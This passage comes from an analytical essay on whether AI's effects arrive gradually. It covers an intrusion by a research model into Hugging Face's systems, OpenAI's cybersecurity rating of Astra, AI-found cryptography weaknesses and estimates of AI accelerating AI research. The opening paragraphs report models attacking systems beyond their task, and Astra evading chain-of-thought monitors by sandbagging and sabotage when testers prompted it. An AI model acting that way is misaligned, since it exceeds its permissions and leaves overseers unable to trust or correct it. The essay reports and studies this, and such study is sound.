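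OpenAI's tests of Astra offer some support for both sides. After the Hugging Face incident, the company put decoy targets into very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, so a more capable model can also be better behaved.

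On the other hand, Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI says Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it deliberately underperformed on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. These results show that an important method of control became less reliable as the model became more capable, but the testers had asked for this behaviour, so Astra might not do it unprompted.

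This casts doubt on the phrase "regardless of capability level". It also makes the good result with the decoys harder to interpret, because a model would also leave a decoy alone if it recognised it as one. OpenAI now describes alignment as its main defence against misbehaving models and monitoring as an additional layer, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's position than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

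### Models that never leave the laboratory

Commercial incentives for oversight are weaker before a product has customers. OpenAI wasn't selling its research model, so no buyer could have refused it. Government checks also come too late, because the American and European procedures apply to models that a company is releasing. Neither was likely to catch a model that its developer planned to keep to itself.

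The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be the fastest adopters of their own technology. These companies face little regulation, their staff are very good at using AI, and they want their models to speed up research. A company's strongest system may therefore do a lot of work on the company's own networks before anyone outside knows what it can do.

Developers have their own reasons to be careful. The July incident compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and delayed its training, and the company now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. But OpenAI introduced these protections after the incident, and the company itself sets the evaluation and decides whether the model has passed.

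The incident also counts against the broader claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The harm to Hugging Face arose during development. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test counts as deployment if the model can reach other companies' computers. In that case, though, developers deploy their models long before releasing them, and the slow spread of AI products does not protect outsiders during that time.

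### Astra's cybersecurity classification

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers, the harm does not depend on whether the hospital has adopted AI.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold for this danger. The company rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-day flaws (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
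- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal.

OpenAI released its first model at the level below, "High", in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. In tests led by experts, Astra had discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Since Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two zero-days while taking it.

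The rating required OpenAI to protect against criminals misusing the model and against the model acting without permission, during development as well as after release. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the systems it ran on, monitored everything the model did and delayed parts of training. It withheld the advanced security functions from the public and at first gave access only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

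OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When the company tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a big improvement, but refusals alone would not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky.

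The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of such a threshold. OpenAI described the research model behind most of the intrusion as comparable in scale to Sol. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether the model met the Critical standard, and OpenAI did not answer, but it later called Astra the first model to be rated Critical. So models that OpenAI had not rated Critical had already broken into another company's systems. A threshold based on capability can miss a less capable system with weak safeguards, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction.

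### The cryptography findings

Mathematical discoveries can have even wider effects, because a weakness in one method may affect everyone who relies on it. Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and it also helps to secure cars and electrical grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography now in use, so governments and companies have started moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist one.

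Some of the new methods use lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions. These methods are secure as long as it is hard to solve certain problems about the points, such as finding the one closest to a given position. The extra algebraic patterns in structured lattices make the methods more efficient but may also help an attacker.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some structured-lattice problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found it. The attack would need a large quantum computer, and it is significant because of how the number of steps grows with *n*, the size of each structured component. An attack that takes 2 to the power *n* steps needs 2²⁵⁶ steps at *n* = 256, and doubling *n* raises this to 2⁵¹². An attack that takes *n* to the power log₂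 *n* steps needs 2⁶⁴ at *n* = 256, and doubling *n* raises this only to 2⁸¹. The new attack is of this slower-growing type, so making the components larger would add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

These calculations leave out constant factors, which are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. It found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two American standards that use structured lattices. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The standards also gain security by adding components rather than enlarging them, so the improvement doesn't carry over directly to them. The panel called the attack's scale "galactic" and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum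 cryptography.

It also expected someone to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic's other results were reassuring because they strengthened the case for cryptography that uses unstructured lattices.

Separate findings were more urgent. On 2 December, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

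Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and that they were moving the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies also plunged that week, while the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Rumours of an imminent solution to P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for cryptography, probably contributed to these moves. Even so, a government, several large companies and many investors changed what they were doing within days because of results from models that nobody could buy.

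So far this has changed the risk and people's plans, but nobody has announced a theft or a blackout as a result. That is still enough to refute the general claim that AI's effects must wait for diffusion. An attacker needs to learn about a weakness only once, while defenders have to replace the affected method on every device that uses it. Some harm is also impossible to undo, because a spy who recorded encrypted messages years ago could still read them after everyone had switched.

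### Particular abilities and general ones

These are thresholds in particular abilities. A system that could only break codes would be just as dangerous to a bank, but nobody would call it AGI. When OpenAI's president described Astra as AGI, he told security officials nothing new about what it could do to a browser. Knowing whether the best AI could do a lawyer's job also would not have helped a government decide whether to replace its cryptography.

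The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay replies, argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee. Generality still matters here because, unlike the maker of a code-breaking machine, a company that trains a general-purpose model may find out only afterwards that the model is good at breaking codes. This is a good reason to test every new model for many different dangers, including models that nobody would call AGI, but it doesn't imply that the dangers all arrive at one point.

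Even a threshold in one ability may be hard to see in advance, because much of a task can be automated before there is any large effect. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. But someone with rare skills usually had to work out whether a crash was useful and turn it into an attack. This bottleneck limited the number of attacks to what skilled people had time for. A model that can do the whole job without guidance removes that limit, even if it is only a little better at each step than the previous model.

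### Resilience and defensive use

Kapoor and Narayanan propose to counter misuse through resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been very costly but at least partly enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI requires no equivalent material, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop a capability from spreading, governments would have to restrict more and more research and products. A single advance that made models much cheaper to train could then defeat the effort, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences.

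Kapoor and Narayanan use the internet as a precedent. In its early years, teenagers could bring down major websites, and worms that spread between computers did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. Fuzzers, which search software for flaws automatically, were freely available to criminals throughout, but defenders got more out of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would handle biological weapons in a similar way. An attacker who gets information from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully.

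The Hugging Face incident is fairly good evidence that AI is useful for defence. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and that Hugging Face had begun using open-source models to reconstruct what happened. Restrictions hindered this work, since according to Platformer, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic for its defence and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. If a government had banned powerful open models to keep them from attackers, Hugging Face would have been worse off.

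But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team, and the attackers still got in. A school or a small water company would have been much less likely to notice them. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that need help, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth.

Early access for defenders has also produced results. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large technology and security companies access to its Mythos model to look for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers then fixed. Early access helps defenders only while others can't use the model, so it depends on a temporary restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such restrictions can help in the short run.

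In cryptography, using AI defensively works best before anyone depends on the method being tested. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. No production system was at risk, so cryptographers could take the result into account without an emergency. The weaknesses the companies found later that year were in methods already in use.

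Slow diffusion works against Narayanan and Kapoor here. If organisations take years to adopt AI because they have old equipment, cautious managers and complicated rules, many of them will take years to replace their cryptography for the same reasons. If other developers could rediscover a secret weakness in six months, and a hospital needs three years to replace everything affected, the hospital will be exposed for two and a half years after the rediscovery, even if it starts work on the day of the warning. Rediscovery could take longer, since a rival needs to look in the right place as well as have a good enough model, but the public warning that such weaknesses exist gives rivals a reason to look.

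Secrecy can therefore provide time but little else. CIRG recommended combining methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't break them all, and designing systems so that operators can replace one method quickly. It also wanted AI companies to share what they had tried, including which methods had resisted attack. A hospital that could change its encryption with a routine software update might need only weeks to respond to the next discovery, but someone has to pay to make that possible before the discovery is made.

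## AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system that does AI research can improve itself, whereas one that finds flaws in browsers does not get better at finding them by doing so. This makes AI research the strongest candidate for an ability with a real threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in their fourth premise, that computing costs, the need for real-world data and researchers' fondness for popular ideas limit the pace.

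The usual barriers to adoption are also low inside an AI company. If an agent working overnight finds a faster way to train models, researchers can use it the next morning. Using AI gives such a company better AI for its next round of research, whereas it gives an insurer cheaper claims handling.

Anthropic is an example of how quickly an AI company can change the way it works. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

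### What people mean by self-improvement

In a July 2026 note for METR, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever better models help to make better models, which already happens. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

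Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which a company's AI progress keeps getting faster even if it hires nobody and buys no more chips. Automating all the research is not enough to produce this. A company could replace every researcher with AI and progress could still slow down, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. I. J. Good left this possibility out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

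### When progress speeds itself up

The economist Charles Jones developed the standard model in 1995 to explain research in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that *A* doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort. The yearly growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *R* to the power *a*, divided by *A* to the power *b*.

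The exponent *a* measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is usually below 1 because additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power (*a* − *b*). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2 to the power (*a* − *b*), so the next doubling takes 2 to the power (*b* − *a*) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

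| *a* | *b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the eleventh doubling | Time taken by the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 12 months | 7 years |

If *a* is greater than *b*, progress accelerates without outside help, and if it is smaller, progress slows. This is a real threshold, but crossing it would not cause an explosion of progress at first. Companies in the top and bottom rows would look almost the same for the first year, and an outside observer might need several years to tell them apart. In the top row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about seven and a half years, so it must stop holding before then.

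Generality doesn't appear in this model, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI is not the threshold. A system that could do nothing except AI research would cross the threshold if *a* exceeded *b*. Matching people at every cognitive task, the usual definition of AGI, would not be enough if ideas got harder to find too quickly.

### How strong the loop is now

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that keeping up a steady rate of progress takes more and more research effort. To see whether AI could supply that effort for its own development, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their calculation goes roughly like this:

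1. The efficiency of AI software has about tripled each year, while research effort, counting both people and computing power, has also about tripled. So developers have had to double their effort for every doubling of efficiency.
2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive. That works out at roughly 15% per point.
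4. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the real figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about one and a half times as productive.

On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to make AI progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still below that threshold, but seems to be getting stronger and could pass it soon.

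They call this calculation very rough, and small changes to it reverse the answer. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, research has been about twice as productive as they assumed, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than assumed, research has been less productive, and the threshold is higher.

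Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used the same model and reached a much more sceptical result. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One way to get similar figures is to look at spending instead of engineers' reports. If running AI takes a tenth of a company's research budget, older research on the trade-off between better models and more copies of them implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point.

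But no AI company has published that share of its budget. If it were half, the same method would give 7.5% to 15%, and the upper figure would reach the threshold. So Naam's disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues depends largely on a number that only AI companies know.

### Limits from experiments, computing power and data

A researcher with an idea for training models more efficiently usually has to test it. AI can come up with the idea and write the code in minutes, but that doesn't shorten a trial run that takes three weeks on a thousand chips. Trials also use a lot of computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that customers never saw.

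The severity of this limit depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher may learn as much from one well-chosen small experiment as a poor one does from ten large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got opposite answers. In one, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could keep progress going. In the other, which accounts for frontier experiments growing larger, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would soon hold progress back.

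Progress could also stall because AI helps with only some of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training still needs just over half as much computing power as before, so its overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call this sort of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

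In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach. The first day's harvest is large, but it is little evidence of how the robot will do with the high branches. Similarly, an AI that speeds up one program by a third overnight may have already found all the improvements it can.

Data is another possible limit, and the one that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize most. An AI can practise programming against automatic tests, but it may need experience of real construction projects to learn how to manage one. Cunningham and colleagues accept that data could be a limit, though they cite research suggesting that most past progress in software has helped developers get more out of the same data. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long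 and rapid acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, the debate about the loop relied mostly on public benchmarks and what AI companies said about themselves. Then METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study conducted inside one of those companies. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

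Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster capabilities are improving than in some earlier period, in this case March 2024 to October 2025. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR got a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

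The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, the factor ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that the real acceleration was smaller. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would not undermine the higher estimate. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

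METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress in AI, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

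Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. These are close to the figures needed to judge whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

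The assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is an important reason, but much weaker evidence of a runaway loop. A company that gives its researchers a very useful new tool will make faster progress whether *a* is greater or smaller than *b*. If *a* is smaller, the advantage will wear off as ideas get harder to find. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see whether the acceleration factor keeps rising when the growth in people and chips does not. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is mildly worrying, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

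The size of the effect surprised experts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the only change was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The faster trend was visible in the scores of unreleased models. Outsiders might therefore be unable to see a company approach the most important threshold in AI.

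### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that.

Cotra reasons that capabilities improve because software gets more efficient and because developers train models with more computing power. Suppose each contributes one doubling in a normal year. For overall progress to be twice as fast, there must be four doublings a year. If computing power still contributes only one, software must contribute three, which is three times its normal rate. If software normally contributed two doublings out of three, it would have to contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times its normal rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times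 because nobody is sure how large the acceleration is or how much of it is due to AI.

Next, she assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in discovering better software. In the simplest model of this kind, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

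Finally, a company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Anthropic had been accelerating for months by the time of the assessment, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. This fits with what Anthropic's staff informally report, a speed-up of about twelve times in their own work. Cotra explains that a tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside. She says this differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people get in each other's way.

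The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, tripling the pace of discovery would take about five times the labour. With a weight of 30%, it would take about 39 times, which nobody believes Anthropic has. The estimate also depends on the starting figure. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4, METR's lower estimate, the same steps give about three times the labour before the adjustment for harder ideas.

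The agreement with staff reports is reassuring only if the reports are reliable, and earlier ones have been questioned. In the spring, Anthropic suggested that Mythos had made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

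Cotra thinks her result makes a rapid takeoff more likely. If better AI speeds up researchers further, they will build the next AI sooner, and she says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic can also support the sceptics. If it took about nine times the labour to double the pace, the same steps imply that quadrupling it would take 30 to 50 times the original labour, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI may well provide that much labour, since a company can run many copies of a model. Further acceleration depends on whether each doubling of the pace gives the company enough extra AI labour to achieve the next one.

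### Longer tasks and earlier forecasts

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do them. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would be completing month-long tasks half the time by about September 2027.

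Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Choosing a research direction is different, because a bad choice may not look bad for months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested models for this kind of judgement in two ways. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

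If models remain poor at choosing what to study, that choice will be a bottleneck. A researcher who spends a tenth of her time choosing directions can get at most ten times as much done, however fast her agents are. This is close to Cotra's figure for the present, so judgement may start to matter more than coding quite soon.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario has AI automating its own development in 2027, has changed its forecasts a great deal this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines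 Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

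The forecasters used METR's best guesses to calculate how much of the faster pace is due to AI. By those estimates, the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In the scenario, AI reached that level five months later than it did in reality. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The new forecasts are therefore only as reliable as an estimate that covers one company and rests mainly on evidence the forecasters could not see. They were still reasonable to revise their forecasts, since METR had seen that evidence and they had expected much less acceleration.

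### Why the acceleration could fade

Nathan Lambert calls what AI companies are doing "lossy self-improvement". He agrees that AI is becoming central to building AI, but he expects friction to reduce the gain from every round. If a company runs a thousand agents on one problem, many of them may try the same thing. Researchers must then read the results, decide which to believe and compete with colleagues for chips to test them. Each round produces better AI, but the improvement doesn't grow from one round to the next. Lambert's objection can be expressed as a low value of *a* in the model.

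Naam grants that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but thinks that real research is much harder than the benchmarks. He also finds that impressive gains look smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress in AI. At Anthropic, for example, engineers contribute eight times as much code, which may have made them two to ten times as productive, and the company's models are improving about twice as fast.

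His other main argument is that the resources behind AI progress can't keep growing at their past rate indefinitely. AI companies have kept up their pace of progress by hiring more people, buying more chips and spending more money every year. Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, and training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Power stations and investors' money will eventually run short, and when growth in these inputs slows, AI will have to speed up research considerably just to keep progress from slowing too. A company could then automate nearly everything its researchers do without making progress any faster than before.

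In his September essay, Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment has since made that claim hard to maintain, at least about Anthropic. His arguments about diminishing returns and resources have held up better, since they concern what happens after an initial speed-up. He expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong and that better data might change his mind.

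The sceptics' case is strongest against an explosion that takes days or weeks, because experiments take time and building data centres takes longer. It is weaker against several years of AI progress at two to four times its old pace. The arguments about friction don't rule that out, and it wouldn't require *a* to exceed *b*. Progress would only have to speed up faster than the easy ideas ran out, then slow down once AI was much more capable.

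### What faster research would change outside

Even a strong feedback loop might not transform the economy quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which produce economic value in general. AI might become extremely good at making training programs more efficient, and at mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at running a hospital ward. Progress would then accelerate rapidly inside AI companies but continue at an ordinary pace elsewhere. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology.

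Products and adoption figures would be a poor warning of AI that speeds up AI research. A company that expected to automate research soon might focus mainly on that and neglect products such as personal assistants, expecting a much better model to make them easy to build later. People outside the company would see modest products and adoption figures until it applied its improved AI to other work.

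Faster research also gives institutions that don't speed up less time to adapt. If a government takes two years to write a regulation and the pace of progress doubles, the models the regulation has to cover will be four years ahead of the ones that prompted it, measured at the old pace. Hospitals replacing their cryptography face the same problem. This can happen without AI spreading through the economy, and the danger to slow institutions grows smoothly as research speeds up.

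In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) questions whether AI safety debates should centre on the loop. He had argued earlier, in his introduction to Naam's essay, that AI would look godlike by 2040 even without an intelligence explosion. He may be right about where AI ends up, but getting there in fourteen years rather than two would give people many more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

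### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI self-improvement might cause discontinuities and calls for early warning, but they don't think AGI is the right thing to watch for.

The events of 2026 support the argument. By METR's estimate, the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, even though its models could not design a useful evaluation and lacked much of what people expect of AGI. Anthropic has a policy threshold for a twofold acceleration due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Neither threshold refers to general intelligence.

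But conceding this exception weakens the argument more than the essay suggests. The essay denies that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects, and the ability to do AI research might be such a threshold. Nobody has shown that it is, and the best public calculation puts the feedback loop somewhat below the strength needed for sudden effects. However, the calculation's margin of error includes both answers, and the trend is upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a slow pace imply that the loop's speed is limited, but not what the limit is. One of those reasons is that researchers crowd around popular ideas. This could apply even more to a thousand copies of the same model, or much less if a company instructed each copy to try something different.

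An early-warning system for this would need information from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want the companies to publish how fast software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could release most of these figures without revealing how it trains its models. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the information could help competitors, which suggests that not all companies will agree.

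Narayanan has also said he would consider it very strong evidence against much of what he has argued if AI companies started giving their own systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. This is a better test than a benchmark, because a company that hands over such decisions has judged that AI is reliable enough to be worth the risk. But this evidence might come late, because a company could double or triple its pace of research while people still signed every purchase order, as Anthropic's staff presumably did in October.

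## Whether the first developer of AGI gains a lasting lead

A company whose AI doubles the pace of its research might also pull away from its rivals. Many people want their own country to reach AGI first because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This term, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom thought that one project would probably gain such a lead if AI went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, but that several might advance together if it took decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described the drop-in remote worker, has argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq was in 1991.

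Narayanan and Kapoor's fifth premise is that the first developer gains no lasting lead. They think that rivals catch up quickly and that a country gains more from using AI well than from inventing it.

### How followers catch up

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first public closed model with an equal or better score. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day when investors took notice of R1. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that analysts had been thinking of AI as similar to nuclear weapons, which spread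 slowly.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little computing power stay close to the leaders. They can invent better methods, copy their rivals' methods, or train their own models on a rival model's answers. Copying can be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

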